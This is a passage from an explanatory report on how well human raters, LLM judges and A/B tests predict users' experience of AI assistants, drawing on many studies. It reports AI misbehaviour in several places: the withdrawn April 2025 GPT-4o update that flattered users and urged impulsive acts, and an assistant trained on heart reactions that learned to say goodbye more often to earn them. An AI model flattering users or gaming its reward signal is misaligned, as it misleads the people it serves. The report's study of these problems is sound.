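| News summaries | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translations from 2020 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in chat about set topics | 0.26 | 0.56 |

Compared with a single human rater, GPT-4o did better on recipes, about as well on news summaries and much worse on chat. On some safety judgments, its agreement with people was below chance. Results on sensitive material were poor partly because models sometimes refused to give a verdict, and the researchers replaced the missing verdicts with random ones. GPT-4o is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of what current judges can do. But the studies of advertising and data analysis, which used much newer models, also found large disagreements with people.

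On tasks where raters scored on a scale, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which language models also pick up easily. If so, on a task where crowd workers miss errors, high agreement with them could mean that the model misses those errors too.

For professional work, it makes sense to compare LLM judges with experts. OpenAI did this in GDPval, a 2025 test of tasks from many occupations. Experienced professionals compared AI output with work by other people in their field, without knowing which was which. OpenAI also trained an automated grader to predict their choices. The grader agreed with the experts slightly less often than the experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI did not treat it as a full replacement for them. The experts are good judges of whether a document meets professional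 standards, but they are third-party raters.

### Why more judges add little

Ai and colleagues tested whether adding judges improves agreement with people, using eight LLM judges from different companies. Each judge compared versions of an answer with an advertisement placed before it, early in it, late in it or after it. The researchers checked how often the judge's verdict matched the human rater's "A", "B" or "Tie". Random guessing would match 33% of the time.

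| | Advertisement labelled | Advertisement unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight judges | 46.4% | 48.7% |
| Best single judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of all eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Small model trained on human verdicts | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The majority vote of the eight judges was slightly better than the average judge and about as good as the best one. As with human panels, voting didn't remove mistakes that most judges shared, in this case a strong preference for putting the advertisement at the end. People preferred it there when it was labelled, but late in the answer rather than at the end when it wasn't. Seven of the eight judges favoured the end in both cases, so the majority vote did too.

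The earlier correction for correlated votes applies here too. If the judges' errors have a correlation of r, K judges are worth only this many independent ones:

K / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Eight judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Using 80 judges would raise that only to about 2.0. Ai and colleagues did not report the correlation between the judges' errors, so 0.5 is only an illustration. They found moderate agreement among the judges, with an average kappa of about 0.4. Models from different companies probably learn similar preferences because they train on much of the same text.

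The score of about 50% doesn't prove that the judges were poor substitutes for people, because the study doesn't report how often a second person would have matched the first. People may often disagree when two versions differ only in the position of one sentence. The small model is better evidence that the judges missed a pattern in people's choices, because it started out worse than all eight judges but beat each of them after training on human verdicts.

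### Can a judge replace a human rater?

In some studies, LLM judges agree with people more often than people agree with one another. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, a judge and a person agreed 59.0% of the time, while two people agreed 47.4% of the time. When both raters chose a winner, these rates were 76.3% and 65.1%, so the judges' lead did not depend on ties. The two judges agreed with each other on 74% of the pairs, and on those pairs they matched people's choice of winner 83.2% of the time.

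An LLM judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, even if it doesn't understand people better than another person does. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A on every pair. Two raters both choose A in 49% of cases and both choose B in 9%, so they agree 58% of the time. A judge that always picks A agrees with a random rater 70% of the time. The judge agrees more often because it predicts the popular choice, while each rater's choice also reflects individual taste and occasional mistakes.

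A fairer comparison is whether the judge or another person is closer to the rest of the panel. Calderon and colleagues turned this idea into a formal procedure in 2025, the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three human raters, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. On each item, check whether the LLM judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters' verdicts. If they are equally close, both get credit.
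3. Calculate the share of items on which each gets credit. Test whether the judge's share is high enough, after allowing it to be slightly worse because it is cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and an LLM judge all rate the same 100 pairs. The developer compares how closely the judge and Ana each agree with Ben and Chloe. The judge is closer on 27 pairs, Ana is closer on 18, and they are equally close on 55. Ties count for both, so the judge gets credit on 82% of pairs and Ana on 73%. With a standard error of about 6.6 points, the judge's nine-point lead could be chance. But if the developer allows the judge to be up to 10 points worse than a person, the result is 19 points above that limit, and the judge succeeds against Ana. To pass the test, it must also succeed against Ben or Chloe.

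The allowance can therefore decide whether a judge passes, so a developer should choose it before seeing the data. Calderon and colleagues recommend a larger allowance when the human raters are experts, because replacing them saves more money. A passing result also applies only to similar tasks and raters. A judge that can replace crowd workers in rating recipes may not be able to replace dietitians in rating allergy advice.

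Most importantly, the test measures how well the judge can replace the raters in the panel, who may be wrong about users. Suppose 70% of third-party raters prefer the more polished answer on every pair, but the users who wrote the prompts prefer it on only 40%. A judge that always picks the polished answer would produce these results:

| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two third-party raters | 58% |
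| Judge and a third-party rater | 70% |
| Third-party rater and the user | 46% |
| Judge and the user | 40% |

The judge would easily pass the test, but it would agree with users less often than the raters it replaced did. Individual differences between raters count as noise when the goal is agreement with the panel, but they sometimes lead a rater to the answer the user wanted. Bavaresco and colleagues similarly warn that people and language models may agree because they share biases.

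The dialogue study has this limitation because language models played its users. Both DSArena and Zheng and colleagues' comparison with Chatbot Arena include the people who asked the questions, but no other people judged the same pairs. A panel of data analysts might have agreed with DSArena's users more or less often than its best judge, which reached 67% agreement.

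## Do human raters or LLM judges better predict users' experience in live products?

Apple said in June 2024 that human evaluation results are "highly correlated to user experience in our products", but it gave no correlation coefficient, didn't say how it measured user experience, and didn't compare its graders with LLM judges. The public couldn't use Apple Intelligence features until months later, so the correlation can't reflect customers' daily use of the models behind them. It may come from tests by employees or from older products.

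Even if a study published the correlation between human win rates and users' satisfaction, we would still need the same figure for LLM judges to know which predicts satisfaction better. A correlation of 0.9 would be a good reason to trust human evaluation, but an LLM judge's win rates might have the same correlation at a fraction of the cost.

### What a fair test requires

Figures from separate studies can't fill the gap. In Chu and colleagues' study, outsiders matched users' ordering of conversations 71% of the time, while the best LLM judge in DSArena matched users' choices between reports 67% of the time. The outsiders were judging conversations with a search assistant and the LLM judge was judging data analysis, so the four-point difference says nothing about which is better. A fair test applies both measures to the same pairs of models and checks them against an outcome that comes from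 users:

1. The company picks pairs of versions that it is about to compare in A/B tests, including small changes as well as large ones.
2. Before each A/B test, third-party raters and an LLM judge compare the same answers to the same prompts.
3. The A/B test measures an outcome that the company chose in advance, such as whether users finish their tasks.
4. The company counts how often each measure favoured the version that did better with users.

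Suppose a company does this for 40 A/B tests that each have a clear winner:

| | LLM judge right | LLM judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters right | 26 | 5 |
| Human raters wrong | 3 | 6 |

The human raters were right in 31 tests (77.5%) and the judge in 29 (72.5%). In 32 of the tests they were both right or both wrong, so only the other eight help to tell them apart. The human raters were right in five of those and the judge in three, and tossing a coin eight times would give a split at least that uneven 73% of the time. With so few disagreements, only an 8–0 result would be statistically significant at the 5% level. If human raters really are right in five out of eight disagreements, the company would need about 120 disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage, or about 600 A/B tests at this rate.

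A cheaper option is to ask users to rate individual answers and test whether human raters or LLM judges predict those ratings better. This can produce thousands of data points from one product, but the ratings capture only part of users' experience. Human raters or LLM judges might predict them well and still miss a change that makes people stop using the assistant.

The test must also give the human raters and the LLM judge the same information about users. If the developer rewrites the judge's prompt until its verdicts match users' ratings, the human raters should get guidelines based on the same ratings.

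### Predicting users' own ratings

Search companies faced this problem long before chatbots. They hire people to label how relevant a web page is to a query, and Google gives its raters more than 170 pages of guidelines. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's Bing began using language models for this labeling.

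They treat the searcher's own label as correct, so a third party can match it but never improve on it. Suppose a crowd worker doesn't realise that people who type a bank's name usually want its home page. The worker will rate news articles about the bank too highly, and hiring more people with the same misunderstanding won't correct the error.

Thomas and colleagues collected careful feedback from a small number of real searchers, then chose the prompt that made the language model's labels match it best. The model's labels matched the searchers' more closely than those of any group of human labellers in the study. Among the human groups, crowd workers did worst, and more knowledgeable and diligent raters did better. The model also cost far less, and its labels helped Microsoft train better ranking systems.

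This is strong evidence against a general rule that human raters are closer to users than LLM judges are, because it compares both with the searchers themselves. But the researchers had chosen the model's prompt to match searchers' feedback. Search companies also use such feedback to improve human raters' guidelines, but training a workforce takes much longer than editing a prompt. The result therefore supports using a judge that a developer has adjusted with users' feedback. It doesn't show that an untested prompt would do as well, especially since Thomas and colleagues found that even simple paraphrases of the prompt changed the model's accuracy.

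The researchers also ran tests on a public collection of 250 search topics, for which trained assessors had written the queries and labelled the documents themselves. The assessors had left notes on what they wanted, and some of the prompts included these notes. According to the notes for "hubble telescope achievements", a page that discusses only the telescope's shortcomings and repairs is irrelevant. Chatbot users rarely explain what they want so fully, so human raters and LLM judges both have to guess more. Relevance is also only part of the quality of a chatbot's answer, which depends on tone, length and detail as well.

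LLM judges did much worse in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, where they had to predict what individual researchers would like. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and two universities built MyScholarQA, a tool that writes reports on scientific literature. It infers a profile of the user from papers the user picks, suggests ways to tailor the report, and then writes it.

The researchers hired 21 computer scientists who already used similar tools. Each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute interview. They gave 1,044 judgments on parts of the profiles, suggestions and reports, and were satisfied in 73% of cases. Common complaints were that a suggestion was too narrow, that a profile described all of a user's work in a way that fit only some of their papers, and that a report was too vague.

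To test the LLM judges, the researchers matched each item a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one of them in a similar style. The judges saw the same background material as the user, a definition of the possible flaw, and six examples. Always predicting "liked" would be right about two-thirds of the time in this design, and none of the four judges did better.

A judge's predictions can contain useful information even if they are no more accurate than that rule. Suppose a judge reviews 300 items, of which users disliked 100, and flags 60 of the disliked items and 60 of the 200 liked ones. It is right about 60 + 140 = 200 items, the same number as the rule. But it flags 60% of the disliked items and only 30% of the liked ones, which could help a developer decide what to check. The study shows that the judges couldn't replace the users' verdicts, but their predictions may still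 have contained some information.

No human raters who were strangers to the users made the same predictions. A colleague from the user's field might have done well, but a crowd worker would probably have struggled to tell whether a profile described someone's research correctly. Few studies in this area ask users. Of 31 papers on personalisation at a leading language-processing conference in 2025, 17 used LLM judges and two ran studies with real users.

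LLM judges did somewhat better at predicting ratings of whole conversations. For *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025), Guo, Ji and colleagues recruited 82 current and former postgraduate students. In each session, a participant spent 20 minutes working with a language model on a research task in their own field, then rated the model on nine qualities. After 604 sessions, ten LLM judges read the conversations and predicted whether each rating was low, medium or high. The best judge, GPT-5.2, was right 51.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

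Guo and colleagues suggest that the judges did poorly partly because they read finished transcripts without having to wait for answers. But GPT-5.2 was most accurate on response speed (57.6%) and least accurate on the reliability of information (34.0%). GPT-4o had the same accuracy on speed. If most users gave the same rating for speed, both judges could have reached 57.6% by nearly always predicting that rating. GPT-5.2's low accuracy on reliability is also hard to interpret, because users may have missed errors that it detected.

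The researchers excluded participants whose ratings correlated below 0.4 with other people's ratings of the same model. This removed careless participants, but also some who had an unusual experience, so the remaining ratings were probably easier to predict. No outsiders rated the conversations, so nobody knows whether they would have done better or worse than 51.5%.

### Predicting readers' votes

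Online forums provide far more data. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question, because popular questions attract more votes. They then tested how well different methods could predict the order of four human-written answers to a question:

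| Method | Average rank correlation with votes | Found the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.00 | 25.0% |
| Four LLM judges | −0.13 to 0.18 | 8.2% to 16.4% |
| Numerical representation of the text | 0.21 | 32.4% |
| Scores for logic, emotion and expression | 0.36 | 43.5% |

All four judges picked the top answer less often than random guessing would. A likely reason is that language models give too much weight to explicit reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to write more popular answers, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. On the real sites, emotional and vivid answers tended to get more votes, while answers with more explicit reasoning got slightly fewer. The method in the last row had an advantage because it learned from real votes.

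Human raters may share some of the LLM judges' taste. One hundred people compared AI-written answers with real ones from the sites and preferred the AI's answer in 60.4% of comparisons, although they thought it looked more human in only 6.7%. This doesn't test whether human raters can predict votes, because the AI's answers were never posted on the sites for people to vote on. It does show that the kind of answer forum voters seem to reward less can win a side-by-side test.

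Votes are also an indirect measure of user experience. Most voters didn't ask the question, and an answer can get more votes because it appeared early or has a well-known author, regardless of quality. Reddit users may also have good reason to upvote a joke that would be a poor answer from an assistant.

### One shopping assistant, three measures

In *SkillChain* (2026), Hu, Xu and colleagues evaluated an Alibaba shopping assistant with blind human comparisons, an LLM judge and an A/B test. Users upload a photo to buy the item, find something in a similar style, or learn what the item is. The assistant follows separate written instructions for each kind of request.

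The researchers compared several versions of these instructions. Engineers wrote one version by hand. A language model wrote another, which the researchers improved by correcting how the assistant chose between sets of instructions. They then refined the content of the instructions to produce the final version. The table shows which versions each measure compared:

| Measure | Final version compared with | Result for the final version |
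|---|---|---|
| LLM judge's average score | Handwritten version | 72.2 against 64.9 |
| LLM judge's average score | Earlier automatic version | 72.2 against 65.2 |
| Blind human comparison | Handwritten version | More wins than losses in all five categories |
| A/B test | Earlier automatic version | More users returned within seven days (+1.61 percentage points) |

The human comparison used 300 real requests, 60 from each category. Reviewers saw the two answers in random order without the systems' names, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements, which arose on 9% of items. The A/B test ran for a week with about 80,000 daily users. The share of sessions in which users scrolled to the end of the answer rose by 4.98 points, and the average time on the page rose by 2.85 seconds.

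The LLM judge correctly predicted the direction of the A/B test, but the human raters never compared the two versions in it. They might well have preferred the final version to the earlier automatic one too. Even then, one A/B test that both measures predicted correctly couldn't show which is the better predictor.

The comparison also favoured the judge unfairly, because Hu and colleagues had used its feedback to refine the final version and had rejected changes that lowered its score, which made a higher score almost certain. The A/B test showed that users' behaviour improved too, which the judge's score alone couldn't establish.

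One result seems to favour the human raters, but they and the LLM judge compared different pairs of versions. For help with practical tasks such as recipes and documents, the judge found almost no improvement over the earlier automatic version, while people strongly preferred the final version to the handwritten one. The researchers conclude that the judge underestimated the improvement on open-ended requests. Both results could be correct if the automatic version was already much better than the handwritten one at these tasks. The published A/B results combine all kinds of request, so they don't show whether the judge was wrong about these tasks.

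The judge and the human raters agreed on 82% of the pairs where both chose a winner. Agreement was 97% on content quality but only 64% on whether the assistant had used its tools sensibly. The A/B test can't show which was right when they disagreed.

### Training a model on users' reactions

A developer can also train a model to predict users' reactions directly. Unlike a prompted LLM judge, this model learns from the people whose experience the developer wants to predict. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for Meta's AI assistant, where users can give a response a heart, called a "Love" reaction.

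Only about 0.1% of responses receive a Love reaction, so the researchers trained the model on a million examples in which they had raised the share to 10%. The model estimates how likely a response is to receive a Love reaction, given up to ten previous turns of the conversation. To evaluate a new version of the assistant, they averaged this estimate over its responses to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts.

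Across ten versions of the assistant, the average estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.80 to 0.99 if the versions are independent. Even a correlation of 0.80 would be useful for deciding which versions to test.

Love reactions are a narrow measure of user experience. They often come at the end of a conversation and are common when people seek companionship or emotional support. However, among new users, a 10-point higher share of Love reactions on the first day went with 8% higher odds of using the assistant in the second week, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as how many prompts people had sent. The researchers warn that retention is much harder to predict than reactions. The model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

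One experiment by Han and colleagues offers indirect evidence about human raters, although they did not ask raters to predict the results of the same A/B tests. Besides the Love model, they had a model that predicted which answers expert raters would find more helpful. They trained versions of the assistant to score well on both models and on a third for safety, varying the weight on Love. The version with the most weight on Love received 28% more Love reactions from users than the version with none, but its predicted helpfulness fell by 16%. Had the company relied on predicted expert preferences, it would have expected users to like this version less.

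That conflict may be unusual, since training for Love reactions pushed the assistant towards responses that earn hearts whether or not they help. For example, it began to say goodbye more often because farewells often receive hearts. The researchers found that Love and helpfulness scores generally rose and fell together. The 0.95 correlation came from versions not trained directly for Love reactions, so it may not hold for versions that learn to exploit the model.

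### Meta's test of its offline evaluators

A later study from Meta compared several evaluators with the results of A/B tests. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours of the current one. They ran each new version of an assistant on 4,832 fixed examples and averaged the predictions. They then used a formula that combined this average with three other facts about the versions to predict the change in engagement over a seven-day A/B test. Engagement measures use, and people may return because the assistant failed to help them.

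The researchers measured success with F1, a score that combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of an evaluator's predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of real differences that the evaluator finds:

precision = correct predictions / all predictions of a difference

recall = correct predictions / all significant differences in the A/B tests

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

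An evaluator can abstain when its result is too uncertain. If it predicts a difference only when the result is nearly certain, its precision may be high, but its recall will be low because it will miss many real differences. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

In the main test, Li and colleagues compared 113 pairs of versions from eight A/B experiments run after they had fixed the formula. The formula predicted 75 differences, and the experiments found 68 significant ones. Of the predictions, 58 matched a significant difference in the right direction, which gives a precision of 77.3% (58/75), a recall of 85.3% (58/68) and an F1 of 81.1%. The other 17 predictions were for pairs with no significant difference in the A/B test, so the formula never predicted the wrong direction for a significant difference.

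On another set of 157 pairs, the researchers compared their method with five other evaluators that Meta was already using:

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with engagement model | 72.7% | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Engagement model alone | 61.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Evaluator A | 44.4% | 49.2% | 46.7% |
| Evaluator B | 44.3% | 47.5% | 45.8% |
| Evaluator C | 45.2% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
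| Evaluator D | 21.0% | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| Evaluator E | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The five were a mix of LLM judges and programs that check fixed rules, but the researchers didn't identify which was which. The figures for A and B are approximate because the researchers had to read win rates from screenshots. Random predictions scored 41.0% on a larger set of 286 pairs, so even A, B and C may have been little better than guessing.

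These results are a reason not to assume that a judge predicts engagement just because it seems sensible or agrees with human raters. But they don't show that human raters would do better, because none took part. Some evaluators may also have had a different purpose. For example, a program can catch broken formatting perfectly without predicting whether users will return.

The comparison also gives the engagement model an advantage, because the model was trained on users' behaviour and the formula was fitted to earlier A/B tests. A developer could calibrate human win rates against past A/B tests in the same way. For example, if raters consistently overvalued long answers, the calibration could subtract the effect of length. A fair comparison would calibrate the human ratings and the LLM judge's verdicts on the same past tests, then use each to predict the results of new ones.

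### Why small improvements are hard to predict

All of these measures work better when one model is much better than the other. Suppose a measure's errors are random and follow a bell curve. The chance that it favours the better model depends on how large the real difference is compared with the typical error:

| Real difference divided by typical error | Chance of favouring the better model |
|---|---|
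| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 98% |

A consistent bias can also hide a small improvement, no matter how many prompts the company uses. Suppose a judge gives a 3-point advantage to the model that writes longer answers. If the model with shorter answers is really 10 points better, it still leads by 7, but if it is only 1 point better, it trails by 2.

A/B tests have trouble with small differences too. Of the 113 model pairs in Li and colleagues' main test, 35 were from different capability tiers, and the A/B tests found a significant difference in all of them. They found one in only 33 of the 78 same-tier pairs. The formula's F1 was 97.1% for different tiers and 66.7% for the same tier. Some of the same-tier predictions counted as mistakes may have been correct, but the A/B tests were too small to confirm them.

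The 97.1% is weak evidence that the formula can identify better answers, because one of its inputs is whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower tier than the current one. Without the formula, the engagement model predicted a difference in 32 of the 35 pairs from different tiers and got the direction wrong in 31. In an earlier set of experiments, the part of the formula that used only the tier reached an F1 of 97.8%. The formula therefore did well on large differences mostly because it included the models' tiers.

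Developers mostly need help with smaller differences. Meta used the formula to choose between versions of a model from different points in training and between different wordings of its standing instructions, and most of these choices were within one tier. Within a tier, the formula's 66.7% was only slightly better than the engagement model's 63.0%, and the difference could be chance.

Correlations such as Apple's and the 0.95 for Love reactions also depend on how much the models differ. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.95 with users' reactions across ten versions, and all the error is in the measure. If the versions differed only a third as much and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.71. To show that human raters or LLM judges predict user experience, a company should therefore report how much the models differed and give separate results for the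 close comparisons.

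## When does a preferred answer fail to help the user?

Predicting users' reactions is useful only if those reactions reflect whether the assistant helped. People can like an answer because it is pleasant, agrees with them or looks easy to follow, and still end up with a wrong result or a worse decision. In those cases, a rater or LLM judge that predicted their preference perfectly would pick the worse answer.

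### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering or agreeable. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

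The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that the ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on thumbs ratings, so better ratings in the test were weak evidence that it served people better.

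The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. Some said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague impressions against good test results, and it launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

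OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI's account gives no figures on how much users preferred the new version, or how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If testers are uneasy about most updates, acting on that unease would block many good ones.

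### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in three large collections of human preferences. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table compares the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

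| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors with their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Preferred answers were slightly more agreeable on average in all three collections. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third.

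Some of this preference is justified, since an answer that agrees with a true statement is usually better than one that disputes it. For valid factual claims, the gap was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The preference is more worrying when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's users may have rewarded misplaced agreement most because the answers were agreeing with their own claims. But the collections also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, any of which could explain the difference.

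Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from these other differences. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On average, people who got the endorsing AI rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

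Being less willing to apologise isn't always harmful, and the researchers could not know who had been at fault in each conflict. They had better evidence of fault in two related experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being someone whom online readers had blamed in a dispute. Participants again rated the flattering reply more highly, and it reduced their willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read the flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read the critical one.

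These experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral option. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included one. After short conversations with three unlabelled AIs (one flattering, one neutral and one challenging), 54.6% of 500 people most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

The results with imagined disputes also matter for hired raters. These raters have no personal stake in whether the user was right, but guidelines often ask them to imagine being the user. Cheng and colleagues' participants did that and still preferred the flattery. For personal advice, it may be better to ask raters which answer would help the user than which one they would like to receive.

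LLM judges can have the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the verdicts of an LLM judge whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge whose criteria played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. Developers should therefore check whether a judge's criteria reward kindness over correcting the user.

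### Plans that look helpful

People may prefer an unhelpful answer because it flatters them or because they can't tell which answer will work until they try it. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025) tested the second possibility with 126 people and 300 maths and trivia questions. For each question, participants saw two AI-written plans for finding the answer and chose the one they expected to help them more. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to follow it, using a calculator or a web search. The researchers rated a plan as more helpful if people using it answered quickly and got the answer right on the first attempt, after adjusting for differences in skill.

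| | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferred plan was the more helpful one | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o's preferred plan was the more helpful one | 59% | 56% |
| GPT-4o and users preferred the same plan | 67% | 69% |

Random guessing would pick the more helpful plan 50% of the time. The users were judging plans for themselves, so misunderstanding what someone else wanted doesn't explain the problem. GPT-4o did slightly better on maths, but with about 150 questions of each kind, that difference could be chance.

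The last row shows how a developer could be misled. A developer who checked GPT-4o only against users' preferences would see agreement of 67% to 69%, which looks respectable, but would not learn that both GPT-4o and the users were poor at finding the plan that worked.

These figures probably understate how well people and GPT-4o can judge plans. On average, only about seven people followed each plan, so the researchers must sometimes have identified the wrong plan as more helpful, which pulls every score towards 50%. This problem doesn't affect another finding, that people were rarely faster or more accurate when they happened to receive the plan they had preferred.

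Balepur and colleagues also examined the 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. In one, users had to find how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game. Most preferred a plan that started with the points from all 15 games, perhaps because that method was familiar, but only 30% of those who followed it answered correctly. Everyone who followed the other plan, which started by working out the points per game, answered correctly. Users could not have seen some flaws in advance, such as when a plan relied on a single search to find the country where a team's sport originated, and the search led to an irrelevant page.

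### Code that saves time

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured whether programmers' preferences matched their productivity. They gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Participants worked without AI, with a chatbot, or with an editor that suggested code as they typed. Being productive meant quickly writing code that passed hidden tests. The researchers inferred preference from how often people accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, rather than from side-by-side choices. They also asked participants to rate the AI's helpfulness out of 10.

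| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task compared with no AI | 10 seconds longer | 64 seconds shorter | 78 seconds shorter |
| Suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat answers copied from | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b seemed to save far more time than the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but it came last on all three measures of preference. In the chat groups, people using the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster than those using the smaller one, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 38.7%. But the differences between the two models in accepted suggestions and copied answers could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that people may not prefer a more useful model, but weaker evidence that they prefer a less useful one.

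GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, so preference and productivity diverged only partly. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, perhaps because 35 minutes was too short.

Participants had understandable complaints about CodeLlama-34b. It took about 10 seconds to reply in the chat, twice as long as the other models, and its suggestions often ignored the existing code or used the wrong programming language. Waiting and deleting bad suggestions are unpleasant even if the work gets done sooner. The low ratings may therefore have accurately reflected how unpleasant the model was to use, but not whether it helped participants finish sooner.

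### Medical answers that people cannot use

A good answer can also fail because of how the user and chatbot interact. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios with answers set by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, such as a visit to a GP or an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

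When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and didn't always act on the chatbot's correct suggestions.

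Each participant used at most one chatbot, so the study doesn't compare preference with success. But it shows that real users didn't describe their symptoms as fully as the scenarios did, which a side-by-side test of finished answers would miss. A doctor or an LLM judge reading the models' answers to the full scenarios would have been impressed. To find this problem, a developer has to watch people use the product and check what they decide.

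### When is preference the right goal?

On matters of taste, the better answer is the one the user prefers. If someone asks for a birthday poem and likes the first version more, no further test could show that the second was better. The same is true of how formal a chatbot is, or whether a story has a sad ending. Hired raters are useful in these cases only if they share or can predict the user's taste.

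Whether users like an answer also matters when they have a task to finish. Balepur and colleagues warn that judging answers only by success risks a paternalistic "eat your veggies" approach. A user who finds a correct plan tedious may abandon it. If two answers work equally well, the developer has good reason to choose the more pleasant one.

But people's preferences can change with experience. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the AI tried to build a relationship, for example through humour and claims about its own feelings. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the more distant ones on a 100-point scale. By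 the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and after a month these versions had brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. A test based on one conversation would have found an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained at the end.

Developers also can't easily tell in advance when tone is only a matter of taste. OpenAI's testers worried about GPT-4o's tone and style, which turned out to be closely linked to the model's encouragement of impulsive decisions. A developer can trust the user's preference for poems, but for advice about a quarrel or an illness, the developer also needs to know what the user does next.

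### Which remedies have researchers tested?

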